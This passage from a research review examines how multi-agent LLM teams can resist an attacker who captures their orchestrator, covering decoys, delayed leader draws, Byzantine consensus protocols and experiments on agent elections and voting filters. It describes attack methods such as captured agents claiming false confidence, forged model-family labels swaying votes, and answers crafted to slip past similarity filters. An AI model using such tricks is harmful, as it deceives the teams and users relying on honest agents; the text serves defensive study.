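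Decoys could require much more computation. Suppose planning normally accounts for 30 per cent of a team's computation. Four decoys that plan as thoroughly as the leader would raise the total to 2.2 times the original, or to five times if the workers also carry out every false instruction in full. Decoys that send only a few generic messages would use less computation, but the attacker might soon rule them out.

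The workers also need to know which agent to obey. A name in the message is a poor guide, since Mao and colleagues found that false identity labels could change which agent an orchestrator consulted. A safer method is for the leader's software to attach a short code to each instruction, calculated with a secret key that it shares with the worker's software. Decoys attach random codes of the same length, so only software with the key can tell them apart from the leader.

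Decoys that send false instructions hide the leader only until the attacker captures a worker, because that worker's software can identify the leader. If all instructions instead go through a relay that drops the false ones and removes the sender's name from the real ones, a captured worker can't reveal the leader. But an attacker who captures the relay learns which agent is the leader and can issue orders in its name.

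The workers' behaviour can also reveal the leader. If the coder ignores four candidates and writes a program for the fifth, the attacker can identify the leader without reading the secret mark. To prevent this, workers would have to reply to decoys and spend a believable amount of time on their instructions. But workers can't safely obey a decoy that tells them to act outside the team, such as by sending an e-mail or running a program on the user's machine. The team could save up such actions and carry them out at fixed times, so that none follows immediately after the leader's instruction. In the river example, all five candidates might ask for a program in the same five minutes, and the code executor would then run only the leader's. This would slow the work, and the attacker might still recognise whose program it was from the result.

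Some of this waste disappears if every candidate does work that the team may use, which is the idea behind choosing the leader afterwards.

### An orchestrator its workers can't see

Hiding the leader's identity from the workers might affect how the agents behave. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared teams of five agents with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader in 365 runs, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages at set points, and the workers saw these changes as automatic policy updates. A keyword search for signs that the workers had noticed the orchestrator produced only false alarms.

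In one task, the teams discussed increasingly coercive demands from a fictional building-management system. Agents could speak publicly or write private notes. Fukui combined the share of private notes with counts of protective and sexual words into a "dissociation index". Under detailed ethical instructions, teams with a hidden orchestrator scored nearly one standard deviation higher on this index than teams with a visible leader. The table shows two simpler measures from the same condition.

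| Agent | Private notes as a share of actions | Words spoken publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 1,433 |
| Its workers | 5.4% | 1,238 |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 981 |
| Its workers | 11.2% | 1,143 |
| Member of a leaderless team | 6.1% | 1,336 |

If the differences within teams follow a bell curve, Fukui's figures imply that the hidden orchestrator spoke less than its average worker in about four out of five runs. An attacker could use that as a clue to which agent is the leader, so decoys would have to copy how much the leader says as well as what kind of things it says.

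The evidence of harm is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The paper measures "dissociation" by counting actions and words, which doesn't establish anything about a model's inner state. The hidden orchestrator was told in its instructions that the other agents didn't know it existed, so speaking less may simply have been a sensible response. Workers used fewer protective words under a hidden orchestrator (24.0) than in a leaderless team (30.7), but the count was also low under a visible leader (26.1).

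Fukui found no loss of quality in a second task, in which teams reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Keyword scoring detected at least one of the errors in all 125 reviews, but it also registered hits in all 60 reviews of a clean specification, so it may have missed a modest decline. The study was only partly preregistered, because Fukui registered the hypotheses after collecting the discussion data, though before analysing it. It also tested only one kind of hiding. Its workers didn't know an orchestrator existed, whereas workers among decoys would know that one of the candidates was in charge.

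### Decoys as traps

A decoy can also serve as an alarm. If no legitimate agent has a reason to contact a fake orchestrator or use its password, either action suggests an attack. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this idea with fake credentials and small language models acting as attackers. The target was a mock records service that leaked a real access key through a debugging page.

When decoys were only placed beside the leak, a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them, found the real key and exported the records in six requests. This happened in one run of each of two set-ups, so it shows only that such a bypass is possible. A decoy orchestrator could fail in the same way if the attacker already has a route to the real one.

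Ghifiardi then ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions, using a model with 4 billion parameters. With the leak in place, the attacker exported the records every time. Closing the leak stopped every attempt. Replacing the leaked key with a fake one that triggered an alarm also stopped every attempt, and it identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. The fake key helped detect the attacker, but it didn't measurably improve prevention compared with closing the leak.

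In a later trial with several attackers, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but visited the debugging page anyway, chose the fake key it found there and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. These were single trials with small models, so they are not a reliable measure of how often such mistakes happen.

When attacks are rare, even a low rate of mistakes can make most alarms false. Suppose attackers target 10 of every 10,000 tasks and trigger the trap in 95 per cent of those, while legitimate agents trigger it in 1 per cent of normal tasks. The team would get about 109 alarms, of which only 9 or 10 would be real. Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute loss of access used in the experiments.

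Cutting off an orchestrator by mistake is especially harmful. An attacker who can plant text might even trick the real orchestrator into using a fake key, which would trigger the team's own alarm and cut the orchestrator off.

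## What is gained by choosing the leader only after the candidates have done their work?

With delayed selection, several candidates each do all of the leader's work, and a random draw then decides whose work is used. An attacker cannot find the leader before the draw because none has been chosen, and the candidates that later lose serve as decoys by doing real work. Capturing the winner after the draw achieves little if the other agents already have its finished work.

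### Letting every machine lead

*Validated Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience* uses this method to make n = 3f + 1 machines agree on one proposal. Messages may take any length of time to arrive, and an adaptive attacker can capture up to f machines. The machines make repeated attempts, called views, each with four steps:

1. Every machine sends its own proposal to all the others. Those that find it valid sign it and reply. Once the sender has 2f + 1 signatures, it combines them into a certificate and sends that out to collect the next round of signatures. A proposal is finished after four rounds.
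2. When the machines have proof that 2f + 1 proposals are finished, they stop responding to all proposals, including the unfinished ones.
3. Each machine releases its share of a random value. Any f + 1 shares are enough to calculate the value, which picks one of the n machines as leader.
4. The machines tell each other what they received from the leader, and each waits for 2f + 1 reports. If a report proves that the leader's proposal got far enough through the rounds, the machine accepts it. Otherwise it moves on to another view, under rules that stop it from contradicting anything another machine has accepted.

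The attacker's f captured machines hold only f shares, one too few to calculate the draw early. Honest machines release their shares only after they have stopped responding to proposals, so the attacker learns who the leader is too late to interrupt its proposal. The attacker can delay some proposals beforehand, but must choose them without knowing which one will be the leader's.

At least 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 proposals are finished by the time of the draw, so it picks a finished one with a probability of at least

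(2f + 1) / (3f + 1) > 2/3

and the group needs fewer than 1.5 views on average. For four machines, the probability is 75 per cent. Erasing a captured machine's latest messages, which is possible on a slow network, doesn't undo a finished proposal. At least f + 1 honest machines already hold proof of it, and any 2f + 1 reports must include one of theirs.

Choosing the leader last requires extra messages and extra proposals. The rounds of signatures take up to 8n² messages per view, because each of n senders goes through four rounds of up to 2n messages. For ten machines, that is up to 800 messages. This was still a clear improvement in 2018, when the best earlier protocol needed on the order of n³. For AI agents, sending messages takes little work, but writing proposals takes a lot, and a team of ten would have to write ten plans to use one.

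Drawing the leader late keeps the attacker from targeting the winner, but a captured machine can still win. The protocol guarantees only that an honest machine's proposal wins with a probability of at least one half. That guarantee can't be much higher, because up to f of the 2f + 1 finished proposals may come from captured machines.

### Cutting the cost

Having fewer candidates can save work. Sony (2025), in *An Efficient Validated Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement Protocol Using Committee*, lets only f + 1 randomly chosen machines make proposals, where f is the largest number of machines that can be captured. At least one of the f + 1 must therefore be honest. With ten machines and f = 3, four write proposals instead of all ten. In Sony's purely theoretical analysis, this design sends fewer messages but takes longer.

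It also seems to give up some protection, because the attacker learns who the candidates are before they propose. If the attacker captures three of the four and keeps them silent, only one candidate finishes a proposal. A draw among the four then has a 25 per cent chance of picking a finished proposal, compared with at least 70 per cent when all ten take part.

Some blockchains reduce waste by using the losers' work as well. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MANTA*, describe a family of designs in which every machine keeps proposing blocks of transactions, and each block refers to earlier blocks from other machines. After a few rounds, a random draw picks one of the first-round blocks as leader. If enough machines have seen that block, they accept it together with every earlier block it refers to. Yu and colleagues estimate the average wait as

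W / P

where W is the time the rounds take and P is the probability that the chosen block is ready for acceptance. If the rounds take 3 seconds and three of four blocks are ready, for example, the average wait is 4 seconds. Waiting for slow machines in each round raises both W and P.

If machines wait for too few blocks, progress can stop altogether. In one example, four machines go through three rounds. If each machine waits for three blocks per round, every honest machine sees the same three first-round blocks, so P is at least 75 per cent. If each waits for only two, an attacker who controls the delays can ensure that no first-round block reaches all of them, and the guaranteed P falls to zero. *MANTA* lets machines move on early and adds the missing links in later rounds, and it runs the draw as soon as a decision looks likely. This cut delays by roughly 30 to 70 per cent in tests with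 up to 50 machines.

An agent team would face the same choice about how long to wait, because some candidates finish planning well before others. The losers' work would be harder to use than it is in a blockchain. A blockchain can combine the payments from several blocks into one list, but five plans for the same task mostly repeat or contradict each other.

If the team took whichever plan arrived first instead of drawing one at random, a captured agent could win every time by submitting a plan prepared in advance. *Let Leaders Play Games* (2026), which has two machines propose a block for each slot, argues against fixed rules such as taking the first to arrive. Its protocol picks one of the two blocks at random, partly to make bribery and censorship harder and partly so that machines with slow connections don't always lose.

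### A few public leaders and a hidden ranking

Abraham and colleagues, in *Beyond Leaderless*, reduce the number of candidates to a handful. Their protocol, Multi-Leader Fixed-View Simplex, extends a single-leader version that Abraham (2026), in *Simplex on a Fixed View Schedule*, describes. The machines have synchronised clocks and start a new view every 3Δ, where Δ is the longest that a message can take once the network is working normally. With k leaders, a view runs as follows:

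1. At the start, each of the k leaders sends a proposal to all the machines. Everyone knows who these leaders are.
2. At time Δ, each machine fixes the set of valid proposals it has received. It broadcasts a signed vote that contains the whole set, along with its share of a random beacon.
3. By time 2Δ, the machines have combined 2f + 1 shares, which reveal a random ranking of the leaders. Each vote now counts for the highest-ranked proposal in its set. If 2f + 1 votes count for the same proposal, they form a certificate, and machines that hold it broadcast a final vote.
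4. At time 2Δ, machines without a certificate vote to skip the view.
5. By time 3Δ, a proposal with 2f + 1 final votes is accepted. If there is none, the next view begins anyway.

Ranking the candidates tolerates failure better than drawing a single winner, because if the top-ranked leader sends nothing, the votes count for the next one.

As described earlier, the attacker has a total budget of f for permanent takeovers and movable crashes, of which at most c can be crashes. A takeover exposes the machine's keys and beacon share, and it succeeds either immediately or after Δ, depending on the version of the model. A crashed machine keeps its secrets and resumes where it left off when the attacker releases it. The attacker can reuse that unit of budget Δ after the release.

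The attacker can use this budget to delay a decision, but can never use it to make the machines accept two conflicting proposals. Any two quorums share an honest machine, which signs only one vote per view, and the ranking gives that vote only one meaning.

Abraham and colleagues' proof that one movable crash can block a single leader forever describes the attack:

1. The attacker crashes the leader at the start of a view, just before it sends its proposal.
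2. A moment later, the attacker releases the leader but slows its messages by Δ, so they miss the voting deadline.
3. Only the leader's own vote supports the proposal, and the machines skip the view.
4. The attacker has its crash back before the next view starts, and uses it on the next leader.

With two leaders, an attacker who can cause only one crash can interrupt only one of them. The other leader's proposal reaches everyone, and the beacon ranks it first with probability one half.

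### Why the ranking has to stay hidden

Adding a second leader isn't enough if the attacker knows the ranking. Abraham and colleagues show this with four machines, here called A, B, C and D, two of which are leaders.

Suppose A and B are the leaders and a decision needs three votes. The attacker crashes A after its proposal has reached only C, then releases A and delays the remaining messages until after the deadline. B's proposal reaches everyone in time.

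| Machine | Proposals in its vote | Vote counts for, if A ranks first | Vote counts for, if B ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | A | B |
| B | B | B | B |
| C | A and B | A | B |
| D | B | B | B |
| Result | | 2 votes each, no decision | 4 votes for B |

An attacker who knows that A ranks first can split the vote this way. If B ranked first, the attacker would interrupt B instead. When the ranking stays hidden until after the vote, the attacker has to guess, and half the time all four votes go to the proposal it left alone.

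According to Abraham and colleagues, interrupted messages also delay two other designs with several leaders. Cadence needs a quorum to include or exclude each proposal, so a two-two split forces it into a slower backup procedure. Mysticeti handles proposals in a public order and can't output a proposal until it has settled the earlier ones.

A rule known in advance has also let attackers win a vote among language-model agents. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents judge whether evidence supported a claim. In one case, five of the eight honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three found that it supported the claim. Two captured agents sided with the three, which tied the vote. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the system certified the honest minority's answer. Xu and colleagues fixed this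 by leaving ties undecided, which lowered the share of tasks decided from 90 to 88 per cent.

### How long a decision takes

The bounds for Multi-Leader Fixed-View Simplex follow from the number of leaders the attacker can interrupt. With k leaders and c crashes, at least k − c leaders get their proposals to everyone. The beacon ranks one of these first, and the view therefore succeeds, with a probability of at least

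(k − c) / k

On average, the machines need at most k / (k − c) views, each lasting 3Δ. With the minimum of k = c + 1 leaders, each view succeeds with probability at least 1 / (c + 1), and the expected time is at most 3Δ(c + 1).

These figures apply to what Abraham and colleagues call good-case views, in which every leader is honest at the start, no takeover of a leader is already under way, and a new takeover takes at least Δ. The same paper also gives a bound that allows for leaders the attacker has already captured or begun to attack. If the system draws k = c + 1 leaders when each view starts, all of them avoid the attacker's earlier targets with probability at least (2/3)^k. Multiplying this by the 1/k chance that the right leader ranks first gives an expected time of at most 3Δk(3/2)^k.

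| Movable crashes (c) | Leaders (k) | Chance of success in a good-case view, at least | Expected time over good-case views, at most | Expected time if some leaders may be captured, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 6Δ | 13.5Δ |
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 9Δ | 30.4Δ |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 12Δ | 60.8Δ |

The figures in the last column apply to groups of any size and are higher than necessary for small ones. For seven machines with f = 2 and c = 1, the more exact formula in the proof gives 8.4Δ instead of 13.5Δ. If takeovers succeed instantly, the protocol still keeps reaching decisions, because the attacker eventually runs out of takeovers, but Abraham and colleagues give no limit on the expected time.

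Using more than the minimum number of leaders can reduce the number of plans the team writes. If each leader is an AI agent that writes a new plan for every view, a team with k leaders and c movable crashes writes an average of up to k² / (k − c) plans per decision. With two movable crashes, that is up to nine plans for three leaders and up to eight for four. The fourth leader also reduces the expected time from 9Δ to 6Δ. The value of k² / (k − c) is lowest when k is twice c.

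Abraham and colleagues also simulated how often a view fails when there is no attacker. They placed 100 simulated machines either in cities around the world or mostly in North America and Europe, and used measured network delays. Each leader had a 1 per cent chance of stalling for half a second. Leaders could also earn more by proposing later, as on many blockchains, where waiting lets them collect more fees. The voting deadline was 4 seconds.

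| Leaders | Views that failed, machines spread worldwide | Views that failed, mostly North America and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0029% | 1.0012% |
| 2 | 0.01296% | 0.01125% |
| 3 | 0.003063% | 0.001350% |
| 4 | 0.002964% | 0.001251% |

Adding the second leader makes the biggest difference because a failure then requires both leaders to stall, which happens about 0.01 per cent of the time. The failures come from leaders that wait too long, since a single leader that proposed promptly never failed in this model. Agents have no fees to wait for, but their calls to a language model can stall too. If all the candidates depend on the same overloaded model provider, they may well stall together, and a second candidate would help much less than it does in this model.

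### Using the method with AI planners

In an agent team, the proposals would be plans. Ordinary software should probably handle the votes and the draw, because Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found in *Can AI Agents Agree?* that language-model agents often failed to reach valid agreement even with no attacker among them.

Suppose k agents each write a plan, m of them are captured, and nothing screens the plans. A bad plan then wins with probability

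m / k

If two of ten agents are captured and the team picks its planners at random, the chance that a bad plan wins averages 20 per cent, however many planners there are. Drawing a single leader in public gives the same figure. Choosing the leader after the planning therefore adds no protection against agents the attacker controlled before it began. If one forged report misleads every planner, a bad plan is certain to win.

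Choosing the leader after the candidates have done their work helps against an attacker who chooses targets during the task. In an earlier example, a publicly drawn leader served for 20 minutes and a takeover needed 10, so the attacker controlled the leader for half the term. Suppose instead that five candidates spend 4 minutes writing complete plans, the draw follows immediately, and the workers carry out the winning plan for the other 16 minutes without further orders. If a takeover begins when planning starts, it succeeds 6 minutes after the draw, too late to change the plan. A secret election can't provide this protection, because the leader has to stay in charge after revealing itself.

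An attacker who can silence one candidate at a time also gains much less. Such an attack stops the work when there is a single leader, but with five planners it still leaves four plans to choose from.

### Work that can wait for the draw

These benefits depend on the candidates' work having no effect until the draw. A written plan meets this condition, but an orchestrator can rarely plan a whole task in advance. In the river-records example, it gets the column layout only when the file surfer replies, and it may have to revise its plan if the program crashes.

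The team could hold a new draw after every result, but this has the same drawback as electing a new leader for every instruction. If one of the five planners is captured and the task needs six draws, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one bad plan wins.

Alternatively, each candidate could do the whole task in its own isolated copy of the team's files and tools. All five would download the records, write a program and run it, and the draw would decide whose answer goes to the user. This takes about five times as much work. It suits tasks such as programming, where a change to a copy of the code affects nobody until the team adopts it. E-mails and payments could wait as drafts until the draw, but a conversation with someone outside the team couldn't, because each message depends on the reply to the last one.

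Isolation also has to prevent leaks. A captured candidate that can read private records and reach the internet can leak those records whether or not it is chosen as leader. Adding candidates makes a leak more likely. With two captured agents out of ten, a single leader drawn at random is captured 20 per cent of the time, but a random group of three planners includes at least one captured agent 53 per cent of the time. Delayed selection is therefore a poor choice for tasks where the main danger is a planner seeing a secret.

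### Plans that a program can check

In the 2018 protocol, honest machines sign a proposal only if it passes a validity test. On a blockchain, this test might check that the payer has signed the payment and has enough money. Any machine can run the test and get the same answer.

A reliable test greatly reduces the m/k chance of choosing a bad plan. Suppose one of five plans is bad, and the team picks at random from the plans that pass. If the test catches bad plans 90 per cent of the time and never rejects a good one, the chance of choosing the bad plan falls from 20 to 2 per cent. But a test that rejects good plans helps the attacker. If the bad plan always passes and each good one has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the bad plan is chosen 39 per cent of the time. An attacker with a copy of the test could also keep rewriting a plan until it passes.

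Some of an agent team's work is easy to test. Software can check that the river program reads only the downloaded file, makes no network connections and returns the largest flood recorded in each decade, but it can't verify that the file is genuine. Open-ended work, such as a research summary or a plan for handling a customer's complaint, is harder to test because there may be many good answers and no single correct one to compare them with. Another language model could judge the plans, but the same forged report might mislead it too.

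One possible test compares the answers and rejects any that differ too much from the rest. Xu and colleagues tried this against captured agents that gave the same verdict as the honest ones but supported it with corrupted reasoning. A neural network turned each answer into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and the filter accepted answers within 0.65 radians of a central one.

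The honest agents' answers varied too much for the filter to work. One in ten lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre of the honest group, while the typical attack lay between 0.58 and 0.85 radians from it. Ninety per cent of the attacks written to evade the filter fell within its limit. These distances come from a pilot with only 40 attacks on ten tasks.

In a larger test with 200 attacks and 400 honest answers, Xu and colleagues set each filter to reject 5 per cent of honest answers. The neural filter caught between 0 and 8 per cent of the attacks, depending on the type of attack. A simpler filter that compared wording caught between 38 and 80 per cent. If these rates held for a team with one captured planner out of five, the neural filter would leave the bad plan's chance of winning at about 20 per cent, while the wording filter would reduce it to between 4 and 13 per cent. Neither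 would help much if the evidence were poisoned, since the honest agents would repeat the same mistake.

A stricter output format reduced the spread of the honest answers about twentyfold without bringing the attacks any closer to them, so the attacks began to stand out. This result comes from a pilot with just eight tasks, but it suggests having planners build their plans from a fixed list of permitted steps, with set fields for the file, the tool and the recipient. Ordinary software could then reject any plan that sends data to an unknown address or runs a program with network access. It would still accept a plan that uses only permitted steps but relies on a forged file.

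## What have experiments with language-model agents shown?

The evidence for changing leaders at random, hiding them or choosing them late comes mostly from blockchains, robots and simulated networks. No published trial seems to have tested any of these methods with language-model agents that take turns as orchestrator while an attacker tries to capture whoever holds the role. But researchers have tested some of the parts such a system would need, by having agents elect a leader through discussion and by building groups that reach decisions without one.

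### Elections by discussion

In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to elect a leader. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and each could message only its neighbours in a network. If the two most distant agents were D steps apart, the group had 2D + 1 rounds, enough for every pair to exchange messages through the agents between them. Each agent then stated whether it was the leader, and the election succeeded only if exactly one said yes.

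Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every election, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 96 per cent, o4-mini in 92 per cent, Llama 4 Maverick in 56 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 19 per cent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better in groups this small. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 69 per cent of the small elections, but it became steadily worse as the group grew from 20 to 100 agents, and at 100 it almost always failed.

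A short program can elect a leader perfectly in a group of any size. Each agent passes on the alphabetically first name it has heard, and after D rounds they all hold the same name. Anyone can predict the winner when the program compares names, but it could compare lottery numbers instead.

In one transcript, agents running on o4-mini invented a lottery while dividing themselves into groups. One agent asked the others for "priority" numbers to decide who should choose first. Six agents ended up with 1, 7, 17, 17, 42 and 43, which left two tied. Nothing made them pick at random, so an attacker who knows the model could probably guess the numbers it tends to pick. A captured agent could also wait for the others' numbers before naming its own.

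Grötschla and colleagues also found that agents usually believed what their neighbours told them. In one group of four, three agents had correctly worked out that everyone was connected to everyone else. The fourth then said that it alone was at the centre of the network and should be the only coordinator, and two of the three believed it. No agent in these tests was hostile, so the false claim was a mistake, but a captured agent could make it on purpose.

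### Voting for one's own family

Many teams of agents mix models from several developers. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied elections in such teams, with 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models. In each round, every agent voted for a leader and sent a message to two others. To win, a candidate needed at least 75 per cent of the votes within 20 rounds. The group succeeded if it elected anyone, so the agents had no reason to prefer one leader to another.

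The table compares elections in which the agents could see every agent's model family with elections in which they saw no family labels. Each figure covers 100 elections.

| Agents | Successful elections, no labels | Successful elections, true labels | Average rounds, no labels | Average rounds, true labels | Tokens per election, no labels | Tokens per election, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
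| 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 | 91,000 | 161,000 |
| 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 114,000 | 208,000 |
| 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 | 216,000 | 403,000 |

The agents split into factions when they were labelled. Del Giudice and colleagues grouped agents that tended to follow each other's votes and measured how closely the groups matched the labels, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The match with the agents' real model families rose from 0.02–0.08 without labels to 0.24–0.53 with true labels.

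The agents formed factions by label rather than by actual model family. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, the clusters matched the false labels (0.18 to 0.35) better than the true families (0.04 to 0.18). Colour labels such as teal and maroon had a similar effect. In one election, a Qwen model that had been told it was Gemma campaigned for a "GPT front" against a coalition of supposed Qwen agents.

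A variant of the experiment closely resembles delayed selection. The agents worked on a difficult science question while they held the election, and the group's answer was the one the winner held when elected. Groups of nine were right 82 per cent of the time without labels and 75 per cent of the time with true labels. Some of the drop came from groups that failed to elect anyone in time.

This study also had no attacker, but its results suggest that anyone who can edit an agent's displayed name could easily influence an election by giving a captured candidate the largest faction's label. Mao and colleagues' results with false labels make this plausible, though nobody seems to have tried it in an election. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents. They tested only open-weight models in short text games, so the effect may be weaker in larger commercial models.

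### Why a lottery may be safer than a debate

Persuasiveness can help an agent win a debate but not a fair lottery. In a debate, a captured agent can flatter other agents, invent facts about its rivals or appeal to a shared label. Agents that believe their neighbours may vote for it every time.

A debate also gives an adaptive attacker advance warning of who will probably win. If each round takes 30 seconds, a seven-round election lasts three and a half minutes. An attacker who can read the messages may be able to spot the likely winner halfway through and start the takeover nearly two minutes before the term begins. A lottery drawn just before the term avoids this because no earlier messages hint at the winner.

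Token use matters if the team changes leaders often. At 91,000 tokens per election, a team of nine agents that elected a new leader six times during a task would use about 546,000 tokens on elections, while a lottery run in ordinary software would use none.

The argument for a debate is that agents can consider ability, but excluding weaker models from a lottery has much the same effect. None of these studies compared a debate with a lottery, so the argument for a lottery relies on reasoning and on the failures of the debates.

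### Agreement with a leader

A leader can also have the narrower role of helping a group agree on one answer. The leader proposes an answer, the other agents compare it with their own, and the group accepts it if enough of them vote for it. Otherwise, a new leader proposes an answer.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes two systems that can replace the lead agent. In BlockAgents, the leader loses its role if it fails to win a majority after several rounds of debate. Trusted MultiLLMN requires two thirds of the votes, gives more weight to agents with good reputations, and changes the leader after every failed round.

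A captured leader can waste time by proposing answers that nobody accepts. If b captured leaders serve in a row before an honest one, a system that changes leader every round needs b + 1 rounds, and a system that gives each leader three rounds needs 3b + 1. With three captured leaders and four-minute rounds, the first system loses 12 minutes and the second loses 36.

Jo's comparison assumes this worst case, but a random draw would rarely produce it. If three of ten agents are captured and the group draws each leader from all ten, the chance that the first three leaders are all captured is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. On average, the group needs 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, rounds to draw a leader that hasn't been captured. An adaptive attacker with enough notice could still cause the worst case by capturing each leader before its round.

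Voting on one proposal at a time can also let a mediocre answer win, even if every agent is honest. Suppose nine agents each have an answer and vote for the leader's if it is at least as good as their own. If the leader proposes the fifth-best answer, it gets five votes, one from the leader and four from agents with worse answers. That is a majority, so the group accepts it without considering the four better answers.

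### Agreement without a leader

Jo's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Some agents write answers and others, the evaluators, score them:

1. Each writer answers the user's question alone and sends its answer to every evaluator.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer a score from 0 to 20 on five criteria, which include contradicting known facts, ignoring the instructions and faulty logic.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with a geometric median.
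4. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

The agents use a broadcast method that stops a captured agent from sending different versions of a message to different recipients. The design assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that most writers and most evaluators are honest.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. If A₁ to Aₙ are the lists of scores that n evaluators give an answer, it is the point z that minimises

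|z − A₁| + |z − A₂| + … + |z − Aₙ|

For example, three honest evaluators might score a good answer (16, 12) on two criteria, while two captured ones score it (0, 0). The two points are √(16² + 12²) = 20 apart, so the total distance from (16, 12) to the five scores is 2 × 20 = 40. Moving the point one unit towards (0, 0) brings it closer to two scores but further from three, which raises the total to 41. The median therefore stays at (16, 12), while an ordinary average would fall to (9.6, 7.2).

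Now suppose the captured evaluators also give full marks to a bad answer.

| Answer | Three honest evaluators each give | Two captured evaluators each give | Total of the averages | Total of the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (16, 12) | (0, 0) | 16.8 | 28 |
| Bad | (4, 3) | (20, 20) | 20.2 | 7 |

The bad answer wins when the scores are averaged but loses by a wide margin when the median is used. Honest evaluators seldom agree this closely, and the more their scores vary, the further a minority of evaluators under the attacker's control can move the median.

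Jo tested DecentLLMs with small open models as writers and stronger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as evaluators. It chose the right answer to 71 of 100 multiple-choice exam questions. Leader-based voting was estimated to get 64 right with a two-thirds quorum and 50 with a simple majority. These estimates are based on the assumption that the leader always holds the worst answer that could still win the vote, not on runs of BlockAgents or Trusted MultiLLMN. A leader drawn at random would often have a better answer.

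The evaluators took about 221 seconds to reach agreement, no matter how many agents were captured. The leader-based systems took longer with each captured leader, but those times came from worst-case simulations of their message patterns.

For one question that Jo examined closely, ten writers' answers went to eight honest evaluators and one captured evaluator. A correct answer won with a combined score of 88.2, and an incorrect one came fourth with 83.0. The honest evaluators disagreed widely about another incorrect answer, which GPT-4o scored 94 out of 100 and Qwen3-235B scored 17.

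Jo then added more captured evaluators to the eight honest ones. The system still chose a correct answer with six captured evaluators, but with seven it chose the malicious writer's answer. An honest majority of eight out of 15 was therefore not enough here, probably because the honest scores varied so much. The malicious answers were easy to recognise because they contained advertisements and altered numbers, so a more careful attacker might succeed with fewer captured evaluators.

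The attacker in these tests controlled the same agents throughout. An adaptive attacker would gain little by capturing one agent in DecentLLMs. But the same evaluators score every answer, so the attacker would know from the start which agents to target. If there were nine evaluators and each takeover took ten minutes, an attacker capturing them one at a time would control four after 40 minutes and a majority after 50.

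Like delayed selection, DecentLLMs has several agents finish their work before the group chooses, but it chooses by score rather than at random. Good evaluators would pick a bad answer less often than random selection would, but an attacker who learns what they score highly could get a bad answer chosen almost every time.

### Weighting answers by confidence

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed trusting agents according to their confidence. Each answer comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1, which either the agent states or a small classifier estimates from the model's internal activity. An agent switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then adopts the answer with the highest average confidence.

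The main tests used seven agents, six of them labelled Byzantine. When all seven could communicate and the classifier supplied the confidence, the agents' average accuracy rose from 14 to 100 per cent. The six were just weaker models that followed the procedure and didn't lie about their confidence, so the result doesn't show that the 3f + 1 rule can be broken. Each set also had only ten questions, chosen because the stronger model usually got them right and the weaker one usually didn't.

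The closest these studies come to testing a captured orchestrator is an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who arranged the agents in a star so that six could communicate only with the one at the centre. On mathematical problems, with agents stating their own confidence, average accuracy rose from 61 to 100 per cent when the strong model was at the centre. With a weak model there, accuracy barely changed on the mathematical problems, from 67 to 69 per cent, and fell from 17 to 4 per cent on questions about safety.

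The central agent in a star network matters a great deal. But in this experiment it only shared its answer and how confident it was. It gave no instructions and wasn't trying to do harm, and the experimenters fixed its position in advance.

A captured agent can easily defeat the method by lying about its confidence. If six agents hold the right answer with a confidence of 0.9 and the captured one claims 1.0 for a wrong answer, every agent that hears the claim switches to the wrong answer.

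### Judging other agents' answers directly

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness and proposed a replacement, Self-Anchored Consensus. It adapts a classical filter from distributed computing, in which machines trying to agree on a number ignore the most extreme values they receive. In one version, a machine that tolerates F faulty neighbours drops up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own. If F is 1, a machine with the value 11 that receives 10, 12 and 50 drops the 10 and the 50, and moves to 11.5.

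Written answers have no natural order, so each agent first scores its own answer and every answer it receives from 0 to 1. It does not rely on how confident other agents say they are. Among the answers it scores below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest. It then rewrites its answer using the rest, and the process repeats.

The table shows the average accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after six rounds of communication, in groups of seven agents that could all talk to each other. The first three tests had one attacker and two weaker honest agents, and the last had three attackers. Each attacker repeated a weak model's answer and claimed full confidence in it.

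| Task | Strong model | Confidence-weighted voting | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 mathematics contest | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

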